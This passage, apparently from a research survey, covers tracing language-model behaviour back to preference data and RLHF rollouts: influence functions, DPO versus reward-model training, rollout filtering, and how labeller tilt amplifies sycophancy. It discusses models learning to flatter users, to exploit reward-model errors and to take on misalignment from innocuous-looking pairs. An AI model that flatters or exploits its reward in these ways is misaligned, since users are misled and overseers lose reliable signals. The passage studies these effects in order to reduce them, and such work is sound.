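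The method is closer to influence functions than it looks. If a response's log-probability were a weighted sum of its average activations, minus a constant for the prompt, the gradient difference in the DPO formula would equal the activation difference from step 4. Cosine similarity would still leave out H⁻¹, the weight σ(−m) and the length of the vectors.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the preference data, repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint and tested the results on 120 real user prompts, with 100 responses each:

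| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels of the same pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the source models | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence for attribution, because removing pairs tests what they contributed. Switching the labels also teaches the model to refuse, so some of the larger fall after switching comes from new training signal. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the pairs were mislabelled. GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred responses by grading answers from 20 language models against a rubric.

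The last row is harder to interpret. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of four models would discard over a third of the data. Xiao and Aranguri also tried several rankings, each giving a different set of four. The 84% is the result for the most effective set.

The side effects were small. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, while switching labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both interventions made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

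On balance, the comparison favours the probe over two alternatives: LESS, which compares gradients, and a method that asked GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair. Of the three methods, the probe reduced the behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. LESS used gradients from small added matrices trained on a random 5% of the data, and it does not use an inverse Hessian. A full influence function might have done better than LESS.

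Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini's toxicity grades. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts that the probe and LESS both used. GPT-5-mini graded about 3.2 million responses in that search, compared with about 756,000 for the toxicity ranking, so at the same price per grade the search would have cost roughly $2,100. For a single behaviour, the probe may therefore cost more than the toxicity ranking. It becomes cheaper if suitable test prompts already exist, or if researchers reuse the activation differences of the training pairs for many behaviours.

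*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of safeguards after DPO on Dolci, the preference data for the later Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of this loss to the same kind of pair, in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request. But filtering does not always work this well. In supervised fine-tuning of an OLMo model, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that removing high-scoring examples mostly did no better than removing random ones, though refusal was an exception.

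### When DPO and reward-model training agree

DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model share an optimum only under certain conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two by the true reward their policies earn, minus the KL penalty. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
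|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Equal if both networks can express the same rewards; otherwise either can be better |

Real systems rarely match so neatly. InstructGPT, for example, combined a reward model of 6 billion weights with a policy of 175 billion.

Attribution also requires the two methods to respond in the same way when a pair is missing, in addition to sharing an optimum. Suppose a short and a long response both agree with a user's false claim, and a third corrects it. The policy has one weight, which sets how often it agrees, and it always splits its agreement evenly between the short and long responses. The reward model can give each response any score. The data contain the usual ten pairs comparing the short agreement with the correction, plus ten pairs comparing the short agreement with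 the long one, which split five to five. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that agrees half the time, both methods give a policy that agrees 69% of the time.

If one pair that favours short over long is deleted, the refitted reward model scores the long response 0.22 above the short one. The average reward for agreeing therefore rises, and reinforcement learning raises the agreement rate to 74%. Under DPO the rate stays at 69%, because this policy cannot change the ratio of short to long responses, which makes the loss on those pairs constant. The correct value for the pair's influence is therefore exactly zero under DPO and 4.5 percentage points under RLHF.

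The mix of comparisons can also affect what DPO learns. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, with each kind of comparison weighted by how often it occurs. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference with unlimited data, but if it can't, they can determine which implicit reward DPO finds.

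In one example, three equally likely responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and increasing the policy's only weight makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third, DPO favours the first response, even though the second is the best, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. If most are between the first and second, DPO favours the second. RLHF with an accurate reward model would favour the second in both cases. The analysis is an approximation for large β. It already assumes unlimited, correctly generated data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help.

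Agreement also depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the responses the policy might give. If every pair compares a correcting response with an agreeing one, the DPO loss depends on the ratio of their probabilities and not on how much probability goes to vague responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy would generate some vague responses, the reward model would score them, and the KL penalty would limit how common they became. Earlier theoretical work argued that DPO needs a limit on how many times more likely a response can be under any candidate policy than under the reference policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO fails even though that limit holds with a factor of 3, so coverage alone is not enough.

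With limited data, the two methods can give different results even if both networks could represent the true reward. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but a DPO policy has to choose each token, so it also has to learn how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k · log d/n, whereas DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. In their experiments with GPT-2-large, reward models also degraded less than DPO as the number of comparisons fell.

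### Whether DPO scores carry over to PPO

No published experiment appears to have scored pairs with DPO, changed the data accordingly and then retrained through a reward model and PPO. Li and colleagues came close by running PPO and DPO from the same supervised models and scoring the same comparisons for both, but they do not report how well the two rankings agree. The overall results were similar. On the ethics test, for example, the DPO models missed 40.3% of the wrong actions, two percentage points more than the PPO models. This is weak evidence about individual pairs, since a pair's contribution can differ between two methods even when they produce the same policy.

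When Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO, and when they weakened the reward model instead, online DPO did better. Their experiments used a small model and measured reward rather than influence, but they show that the conditions under which the two methods agree can fail in real language models.

PPO also uses a second network, the reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that which pairs are useful varies between model families. Wang and colleagues calculated training weights for one reward model, and the weights worked much less well for a reward model from another family. A DPO score calculated on a Llama policy could therefore be a poor guide to PPO with a reward model built on Qwen, even if PPO trains the same policy.

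The effects of large groups of pairs that consistently favour the same behaviour are the most likely to carry over from direct training to training with a reward model. A reward model fitted to thousands of pairs that prefer compliance with harmful requests would probably score compliance more highly too, and PPO would then encourage it. The OLMo 2 data would be good for checking this, because the pairs and the starting checkpoint are public. There is much less reason to expect the two methods to agree on single pairs, because their effects are small and depend more on what each network can express and on the other comparisons in the dataset.

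## Tracing behaviour to the responses rewarded during training

During PPO or GRPO, the policy's own rollouts are the only texts that change its weights, so researchers can attribute behaviour to rollouts without using the preference pairs. Each rollout has its own term in the PPO objective, and the batch stays fixed while the algorithm takes gradient steps on it, so two of the influence formula's four conditions hold within a batch. TracIn can be used despite the lack of a minimum, because it follows individual training steps.

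Some stages of training, such as the last stage of Tülu 3, have no preference pairs. Rollouts are also easy to read as evidence. If a policy has learned to agree with false claims, its early rollouts show which agreeing responses received high rewards and on which prompts. Nautiyal's study of the planted nonsense word also traces behaviour to rollouts.

The drawback is that each training run generates new rollouts, so rollout scores apply only to the run that produced them. Correcting a bad preference pair, by contrast, improves every reward model that developers later fit to the dataset. Rollout scores are therefore more useful for explaining a finished run, or correcting one in progress, than for cleaning a dataset.

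### Scores within one batch

*A Snapshot of Influence* was the first study of data attribution for reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps collecting its own data. Because each policy update changes the data collected next, the study examines one batch at a time to find which records moved the policy in a given direction during that round of updates. A record is one action in one situation in a control task, or a prompt with a complete response in RLHF.

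The score comes from TracIn. For record i it is

I_i = ∇f(θ) · ∇L_i(θ)

summed over the gradient steps that used the record. L_i is the record's term in the PPO objective and f is the quantity of interest. A positive score means that the record helped to raise f.

The study proposes two choices for f. One is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. The other, a proxy for expected reward, is the batch average of Â · log π(y|x), where Â is the advantage that PPO has already calculated.

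The reward target is somewhat circular. At the start of a round, the gradient of a record's PPO term is Â · ∇log π(y|x), and ∇f is the average of these gradients. The score therefore measures whether a record pulls the weights in the same direction as the batch average. Suppose four rollouts pull a single weight by +3, +2, +1 and −2. The average is +1, so the last rollout gets a negative score and counts as "harmful". Dropping it raises the average to +2. If most of the highly rewarded rollouts in a batch flatter the user, a highly rewarded response that corrects the user could count as harmful.

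One could instead trace a behaviour by using as the target the average of (g − average g) · log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, with the values of g held fixed. The gradient of this target equals the gradient of the behaviour's rate, so a rollout's score would estimate how much that rollout raised or lowered the rate. The published language-model experiments use reward-based targets, which are better suited to speeding up training than to explaining a behaviour.

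One explanation comes from FrozenLake, a control task in which an agent has to cross a small grid without falling into a hole. The study compared PPO's advantage estimates with averages of the returns the agent actually obtained. Many of the most harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors, so PPO reinforced steps away from the goal and discouraged steps towards it. The error was in PPO's estimate of the expected reward, not in the reward itself. The same could happen in RLHF, so a harmful rollout isn't necessarily evidence of bad human feedback.

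In a driving task, the study tracked which training records led the agent to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the highest-scoring records were any in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records came from similar traffic situations. Near the end, almost all scores were near zero and mostly noise. The explanation for a behaviour can therefore change during a run. If language models learn in a similar way, a policy might first learn to agree more often in general and only later learn when agreement is rewarded, though no language-model experiment in the study tests this.

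### Removing harmful rollouts during training

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) uses the scores to filter training data. In each round, the policy generates a batch, IIF scores every record and removes some or all of those with negative scores, and PPO trains on the rest. To save time, IIF calculates both gradients once, at the round's starting weights. On six control tasks, it matched the best performance of ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing a similar number of records at random made training worse.

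The language-model experiment used GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. The policy continued prompts of 10 to 15 tokens from a dataset chosen for toxic content, and a ready-made hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. Each of the 109 rounds had 256 rollouts. For f, the study used the log-probability of the whole response, weighted by the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's score enters. The original reward target improved training at first, but performance soon levelled off at about the same level as ordinary PPO.

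IIF removed about half of the rollouts in each round. This cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including about 2 seconds to calculate the scores. IIF needed about a third as many rounds to match ordinary PPO, and it converged to a higher reward in about a quarter of the time. Toxicity also fell more when measured on different prompts and with a different classifier, so the policy had not merely learned to exploit the classifier used in training.

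This result is strong evidence for training efficiency but weaker evidence for attribution. As the example with four pulls shows, removing the rollouts that disagree with the majority makes the remaining ones push harder in a common direction. Some of the gain may come from this stronger push, even if the removed rollouts did no lasting harm. The scores also have no clear counterfactual meaning, a limitation stated in the study. They estimate a rollout's contribution to one round of updates, but the policy then generates new data and trains on it.

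### Following a rollout through later rounds

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explicitly define the counterfactual as deleting one use of one record and continuing training with whatever data the altered policy would generate. Their method uses the recorded run to estimate how much this would change the final value of f.

Let Δ be the change in the policy's weights caused by the deletion. Immediately after the update that used the record, it is

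Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(record)

where η is the learning rate, b the number of records in that gradient step and ℓ the PPO loss. Every later update then transforms Δ:

Δ_new = (I − ηH) · Δ + B · Δ_start

Here I is the identity matrix, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current minibatch, and Δ_start is the value of Δ when the policy generated the current batch. The matrix B is −η times the average of ∇ℓ(x) · ∇log π(x)ᵀ over the records x.

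The optimisation term, (I − ηH) · Δ, describes the effect of continuing to train on the same data from slightly different weights. The sampling term, B · Δ_start, accounts for new data. A changed policy generates some responses more often and others less often, so their gradients count for more or less. The sampling term is zero for the rest of the round in which the record was used, because the batch already exists. After the last update, the record's score is ∇f · Δ. One backward pass through the recorded run computes the scores of all records at once.

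In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some records seemed harmful when scored over one round but improved the policy in the longer run. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each subset, letting the altered policy collect new data for the second round. They then calculated the linear datamodelling score:

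| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking the later updates improves on TracIn, but adding the sampling term makes almost no difference. Even with both terms, the predicted ranking of the subsets correlates only weakly with the measured one (about 0.2), perhaps partly because of noise that remains after 32 runs.

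Liu and colleagues also built a filtering method, RINSE, on the version without the sampling term. RINSE trains normally for a few rounds, scores all their records, removes the worst, and retrains on the rest from the point where those rounds began. On the control tasks, it matched ordinary PPO with 43% fewer rollouts on average. With GPT-Neo and the same hate-speech classifier, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, its text was no less fluent or varied. The comparison is a little unfair to IIF, because both methods removed only 10% of the rollouts, whereas IIF had removed about half in its own experiment.

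RINSE's second pass reuses the recorded rollouts, so the altered policy generates no new data until the window ends. The optimisation term alone is therefore the appropriate estimate for that pass, and RINSE's success does not show that the sampling term is unimportant.

Other methods estimate the influence of training samples or prompts, which can be reused from one run to the next. RFT-Inf, introduced by Haoru Tan and others in 2025, estimates how removing a training sample would change the final training reward. A method by Erle Zhu and others from the same year scores prompts using previously recorded responses, which avoids generating new rollouts. Rege describes this method as a surrogate for the full counterfactual. Developers can drop a bad prompt from the next run, which they can't do with a rollout, but neither method traces influence back to human preferences.

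### From rollouts back to preference pairs

A rollout score shows which responses training reinforced, but not why the reward model scored them highly. The formula below would extend the calculation to the preference pairs. It is derived here from published components, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

Let s_i be the change in the final behaviour for each unit of extra advantage given to rollout i. RL-IF's backward pass provides it:

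s_i = (η/b) · u · ∇log π(y_i|x_i)

where u is the gradient of the behaviour measure, carried back from the end of the run to the update that used the rollout. If several gradient steps used the rollout, s_i is the sum over those steps. Deleting the rollout takes away its whole advantage A_i, so it changes the behaviour by about −s_i · A_i.

Giving a preference pair z more weight has a different effect. It changes the reward model's weights, and with them the reward of every rollout in every round. If δA_i is the resulting change in the advantage of rollout i, the effect on behaviour is

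δE[g] = Σ s_i · δA_i

summed over all rollouts in the run. If the algorithm subtracts the mean reward for each prompt, δA_i is the change in the rollout's reward minus the average change for that prompt. The influence formula for the reward model supplies these changes. In the recursion for Δ, deleting a rollout adds a disturbance to the updates that used it, while changing a pair adds one to every update.

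A preference pair that barely changes any single reward can therefore have a larger total effect than a single rollout. Suppose a run has 100 rounds of 256 rollouts, and every s_i has the same size, positive for responses that agree with a false claim and negative for those that correct it. If a pair raises the advantage of every agreeing rollout by 0.001 and lowers that of every correcting rollout by 0.001, its total effect is 25,600 × 0.001 = 25.6 times the size of s_i. Deleting one rollout with an advantage of 1 has an effect equal to the size of s_i.

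Finding the most influential rollouts and then looking for the preference pairs that raised their rewards can miss important pairs. A rollout whose reward equals the average for its prompt has an advantage of zero, so deleting it has no estimated effect and this method would ignore it. The sum still includes that rollout, and its s_i can be large, in which case a small change in its reward would change the behaviour.

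The full calculation is feasible if the recorded run is available. It subtracts the average reward gradient for each prompt from the gradient of each of that prompt's rollouts, multiplies each difference by s_i, and sums the results into a single vector v. The influence of any pair z is then −v · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z), where H and ℓ are now those of the reward model. A run like the GPT-Neo experiment, with 109 rounds of 256 rollouts, would need 27,904 reward gradients.

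This is the unrolled derivative from the two-stage approach, written as a sum over rollouts. It should agree with the covariance formula for a policy that has reached its optimum, and it follows the actual updates for a run that stops early. The derivation leaves out PPO's clipping and value network, and assumes that the algorithm does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. If damping makes the reward model's influence scores too small for a whole class of responses, the errors are all in the same direction and do not cancel over thousands of rollouts.

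The toxicity experiments could not have tested this step because their reward came from a classifier trained on labelled texts, so there were no preference pairs to trace. One could apply the same formula to the classifier's training examples, since each contributes a term to the classifier's loss, but a direct test requires a reward model whose training comparisons are available.

### Replaying old rollouts or generating new ones

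Both kinds of score depend on whether the recorded rollouts are replayed through the altered policy or the altered policy generates its own. The two procedures are the same when the dataset is fixed, but Rege proves that they can give opposite answers in reinforcement learning.

The proof uses a learner that chooses between two options, called arms, and raises the probability of an arm that gives a reward. The learner divides each reward by the probability it had of choosing that arm, so a reward from an unlikely choice counts for more. To simplify slightly, suppose both arms always give a reward of 1. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing arm 1, chooses it, and raises the probability to 50%. It then takes a second, very large step. The probability of choosing arm 1 ends at 95.3% if the learner chooses arm 1 again, and at 4.7% if it chooses the other arm.

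Now let the first reward count slightly more, so that the probability after the first step is 51%:

| Second choice | Final probability from 50% | Final probability from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 (replayed) | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Other arm (replayed) | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| New choice, on average | 50.0% | 50.8% |

Whichever choice is replayed, the extra weight on the first reward lowers the final probability of arm 1 by about 0.1 percentage points, because choosing arm 1 is now less surprising and choosing the other arm is more surprising. If the learner chooses again, the extra weight raises the final probability of arm 1 by 0.8 points, because arm 1 has become the more likely choice. Rege's informal explanation of the result involves an arm that gives no reward, but in this model a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged. The proof relies on the large second step.

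In general, Rege shows that

(effect with new data) = (average effect with replayed data) + Σ (change in the probability of c) · (final outcome after c)

where c runs over all the ways in which training could continue. Replay gives only the first part. The second part is large if the altered learner becomes more likely to collect data that lead to a very different outcome.

No amount of replay can recover the second part in general, as a simple case from Rege's proof shows. A learner's state is a single number ε, which is 0 in the recorded run. In the next round it observes a 1 with probability σ(γε) and otherwise a 0, and the final outcome equals that observation. With ε at 0, the probability is 50% for any γ. Replaying a recorded observation always gives the same outcome. The true derivative of the expected outcome with respect to ε is γ/4, but nothing in the recorded data or the replays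 depends on γ.

This problem largely doesn't arise in RLHF with a fixed reward model, because a language model's probabilities are known. The counterpart of γ is how those probabilities change with the weights, which the sampling term in RL-IF uses. The disagreement is therefore about how much new data matter, and they seemed to matter hardly at all on Ant and HalfCheetah.

The two results are compatible because Rege proved that replay can fail, while Liu and colleagues measured how often the correction helped in particular cases. Their tests had only one later round in which the altered policy could collect new data. The learning rate was 0.0001, and a KL penalty kept each round's policy close to the previous one. Rege's analysis predicts a small difference between replay and new data under such conditions. In the two-armed example, if the learning rate η is small and no action becomes too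 improbable, this difference is at most proportional to η², whereas the effect of a single record is proportional to η.

Some direct evidence shows that conditions matter. On FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues deleted single records and compared the predicted effects with 256 retraining runs. The correlation was 0.69 with the sampling term and 0.46 without it. The lower figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference is suggestive at best. But FrozenLake had a learning rate of 0.005 and, in the listed settings, no KL penalty, compared with penalties of 1 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Ant. The loss was also much flatter on FrozenLake than on either robot. A flat loss lets a change in the weights persist, and a large learning rate makes new data more likely to amplify it.

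The robot results may instead show that RL-IF's estimate of the sampling term adds nothing, and not that new data have no effect. The estimate accounts for how the policy's choice of action changes in each recorded situation, but not for how often the robot gets into that situation. This leaves out a large part of the effect in a walking task, where each movement determines the next position. In RLHF with one response per prompt, the problem disappears if one treats the whole response as a single action, because the policy does not affect which prompt comes next.

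It is also unclear how the gap grows over a longer run. Rege's limit for the two-armed example grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is 10,000 times higher with 100 rounds to go than with one. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling term stays a modest correction if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record was used. Without such a schedule, their more general limit compounds, so a sampling term that could add 1% to the estimated effect in each round could add up to 170% over 100 rounds. These are worst cases, and the true gap may be far smaller. Liu and colleagues call it an open question when sampling effects become dominant.

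New data seem most likely to matter for rare behaviours. If a policy shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses, a batch of 64 rollouts has a 53% chance of containing no examples. Whether the behaviour spreads may depend on whether an example appears early and gets a high reward. The large differences between Nautiyal's identical runs fit this account but don't prove it. A replay of recorded rollouts cannot show a behaviour spreading if those rollouts never contained it.

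A longer RLHF experiment could help settle when attribution needs the sampling term. Researchers could remove a group of rollouts from an early round, continue the run once with the recorded rollouts and several times with new ones, and compare the policies after 1, 5, 20 and 100 rounds. If the policies trained on recorded and new rollouts still agree after 100 rounds, the score without the sampling term, which takes less compute, is good enough for that setting. Otherwise, attribution has to include the sampling term or use new rollouts. The experiment should cover runs with and without a KL penalty, and at least one behaviour that is rare at the start.

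Rege also defines intermediate versions, in which the altered learner affects new data for L rounds and the data then follow the original policy's probabilities. Setting L to 0 gives replay, averaged over possible continuations, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives the full counterfactual. Increasing L until the result stops changing would show how many rounds of the learner's effect on new data a method needs to include.

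All of this also applies to preference pairs, perhaps more strongly, because an altered reward model scores the altered policy's responses in every round, so the two changes can reinforce each other.

### When the policy also produces the next comparisons

In iterated RLHF, people compare new responses from the policy, and developers refit the reward model to their choices. The policy then influences its own future reward. Gauthier and colleagues calculate what a policy would maximise if it took this influence into account:

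r(x,y) + ḡ · I(x,y)

I(x,y) is the influence of a response on the reward model's weights, and ḡ is the average of ∇r over the policy's responses. The second part, the steering term, estimates how much the average score of the policy's responses would rise if the reward model were trained on this response. For comparisons, I(x,y) becomes the influence of a pair of responses, one from the policy and one reference response, averaged over reference responses.

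Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out the steering term, so the policy can exploit and reinforce the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues find this particularly likely if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. If the reward model learns by squared error, their practical version of the term is −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖², where U is a response's true quality. This counteracts the problem by lowering the effective reward of overrated responses and raising that of underrated ones.

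In practice, the labellers' judgements define U, so the steering term corrects the reward model's errors about what the labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own mistakes. If the labellers consistently prefer flattery, the reward model underrates flattery relative to their labels until it has learned the preference, and in the meantime the steering term encourages the policy to flatter.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, a simpler procedure than PPO. A frozen copy of a Llama model supplied the preferences in place of people, and only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

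| Method compared with ordinary iterated RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering term using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Steering term estimated from the reward model's last two versions | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The improvement behind the 63.2% result could come from extra judgements by the labelling model rather than from anticipating the next reward model. To calculate the term, the method uses the labelling model to compare each candidate response with the reference response, and ordinary RLHF does not have these comparisons when it chooses a response. The estimated version avoids this problem, but its advantage is small. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.057 on a two-sided one.

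This loop can strengthen or weaken the effect of an early preference pair. As a rough illustration, suppose that a pair stays in the dataset and shifts one weight of the reward model by 1, and that the resulting change in the policy leads to new comparisons that shift the weight by a further k in the next round. After many rounds, the total shift approaches 1/(1 − k), as long as k is between −1 and 1. With k = 0.5 the pair has twice its direct effect, and with k = −0.5 it has two thirds of it. If k is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing, which resembles the collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe. An influence score calculated from the final dataset captures only the direct effect, because it is calculated as if the later comparisons were independent of the early pair.

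Whether recorded data suffice to estimate k depends on the labellers. If the probability that people prefer one response to another does not depend on the policy, the policy affects new comparisons only by changing which responses are compared, and the probabilities of those responses are known. Researchers can then estimate k by reweighting the recorded comparisons, if those comparisons include enough of the responses the altered policy would give. But people may come to like a style because they have seen a lot of it, or developers may choose new prompts by looking for the current policy's weaknesses. Rege proves that if the learner affects the prompts or rewards in an unknown way, data from the original run do not determine the counterfactual, even if every update rule is known.

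## Looking for patterns in the data instead of single comparisons

All the methods so far score individual training examples, whether preference pairs or rollouts. But many behaviours probably come from a weak tendency spread over thousands of pairs. Suppose the ten-pair example had a thousand pairs in the same proportions, 600 favouring agreement and 400 favouring correction. Removing one pair that favours agreement would lower the agreement rate by only 0.07 percentage points, while reversing the labels on 100 of them would lower it from 69% to 50%. All 600 would have the same influence score, so a list of the top ten would be an arbitrary sample. It would be more useful to report that labellers chose agreement 60% of the time.

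A ranking can also mislead because it always puts some pairs at the top, even when most of the data point the other way. If only 400 of the thousand pairs favoured agreement, training would make agreement rarer. The top-scoring pairs for agreement would still be ones in which a labeller preferred it, and each would score higher than before because such pairs would now be in the minority.

Single pairs may not even look relevant to the behaviour being traced. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used an existing method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs that would transmit sycophancy or misalignment. These pairs appear unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened it compared with DPO on a random subset. A person reading the top-ranked pairs one by one would probably find nothing wrong. Because the pairs were selected for this effect, the experiment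 shows that weak signals can add up, but not how often they do so in ordinary data.

Collecting more labels does not remove a tendency that labellers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may be one source of such a tendency, though they have not tested this.

### How a tilt in the reward changes behaviour

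*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, follows one such tendency from labellers' choices to the policy. As in the earlier examples, the behaviour measure g is agreement with a user's false belief. Taking the reward as given, the ideal policy's agreement rate on a prompt changes by

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is computed over responses sampled from the reference policy, and Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the same responses. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the β used here, so its "small β" means a policy held close to the reference policy.

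The formula follows because the trained policy's average of g equals the reference policy's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z(x), and subtracting the reference policy's average of g leaves the covariance. It covers the whole change from the reference policy and is exact for any β, unlike the formula for a single preference pair.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

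where p is the reference policy's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over all others. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small if the reference policy hardly ever agrees with false claims, unless the reward gap is large compared with β. With p at 0.1%, a gap of 7β would be enough to bring agreement to about half.

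For a large β, the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of the others. This gap is much easier to estimate than m₁ and m₀, but it can point the wrong way. In the earlier example with three responses, the correcting response has a reward of 1.0, the agreeing one 0.8 and the vague one 0. The correcting and vague responses average 0.71, weighted by how often the reference policy gives them, so the mean reward gap is +0.09 in favour of agreement. The exact agreement rates are:

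| β | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% |
| 5 | 30.3% |
| 2 | 30.4% |
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 27.6% |
| 0.25 | 21.1% |

Weak training mainly takes probability away from the vague response, which makes the other two more likely. Stronger training concentrates probability on the correction, which has the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a few corrections have very high rewards and the rest score below every agreeing response. Agreeing responses then have a higher mean reward than corrections, but strong enough training still reduces agreement.

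A similar formula describes best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response is kept if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. The agreement rate therefore changes by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)). As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring responses.

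### How labellers' choices tilt the reward

The second part of the theory asks which preferences produce a positive mean reward gap. Take every combination of one agreeing and one correcting response, and let P be the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds:

B(x) = average of log(P/(1 − P))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. So if labellers follow that model exactly, and the reward model is flexible and has unlimited data, B(x) equals the mean reward gap. In the ten-pair example, labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time, so B is ln 1.5, which is also the fitted reward for agreeing.

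In this ideal case, comparisons between two agreeing responses don't affect the gap, but with limited data they can. In the earlier comparison of DPO and RLHF, for example, deleting one such pair changed how often the RLHF policy agreed.

The gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided preferences. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is terrible and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign can flip in this way even if agreement wins almost every comparison.

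This counterexample is of limited importance because it applies only to weak training. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that agrees half the time, the agreement rate in the example would rise to 67%, because the trained policy would stop giving the terrible response. Agreement would fall only if training were weak enough to put β above about 10. For a strongly trained policy, how often the agreeing response gets the higher reward could predict the change in agreement better than the mean reward gap does.

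The statistic can also fail if no set of scores fits the labellers' preferences. In the paper's example with four responses, preferences run in a circle: labellers prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. B is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards have a mean gap of −0.07. A large enough B still guarantees a positive gap. The threshold is 0.22 if all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average.

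### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested answer or an "Are you sure?" after a first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it if it was wrong. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion weights, then scored all 128.

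The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models. A policy trained on these rewards would therefore have an incentive to confirm the user's mistake on those prompts and to correct it on the rest.

The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the study didn't control for length or tone, so some of the tilt could be a preference for encouraging language. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing with it isn't a mistake.

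In the second test, a different model answered the same prompts without being told to agree or correct, and a reward model picked the best of N responses. On prompts with a tilt towards agreement, the selected responses agreed more often as N increased, and on the other prompts they agreed less often. The prediction held, but the test was fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The test still shows that a gap measured on instructed responses carries over to spontaneous ones from another model.

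A public version of that model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than the model it started from. The share of tilted prompts would not predict this, since most tilted towards correction. Perhaps the gaps were larger on the minority that tilted towards agreement, or the PPO run used a reward model with a different tilt.

None of these experiments tested the step from labels to reward. Shapira and colleagues proved it for an ideal reward model, but they did not measure B in real preference data, or change labels and refit a reward model. A tilt could also come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on the same data with the same settings and found systematic differences that depended on whether the base model was Llama or Gemma.

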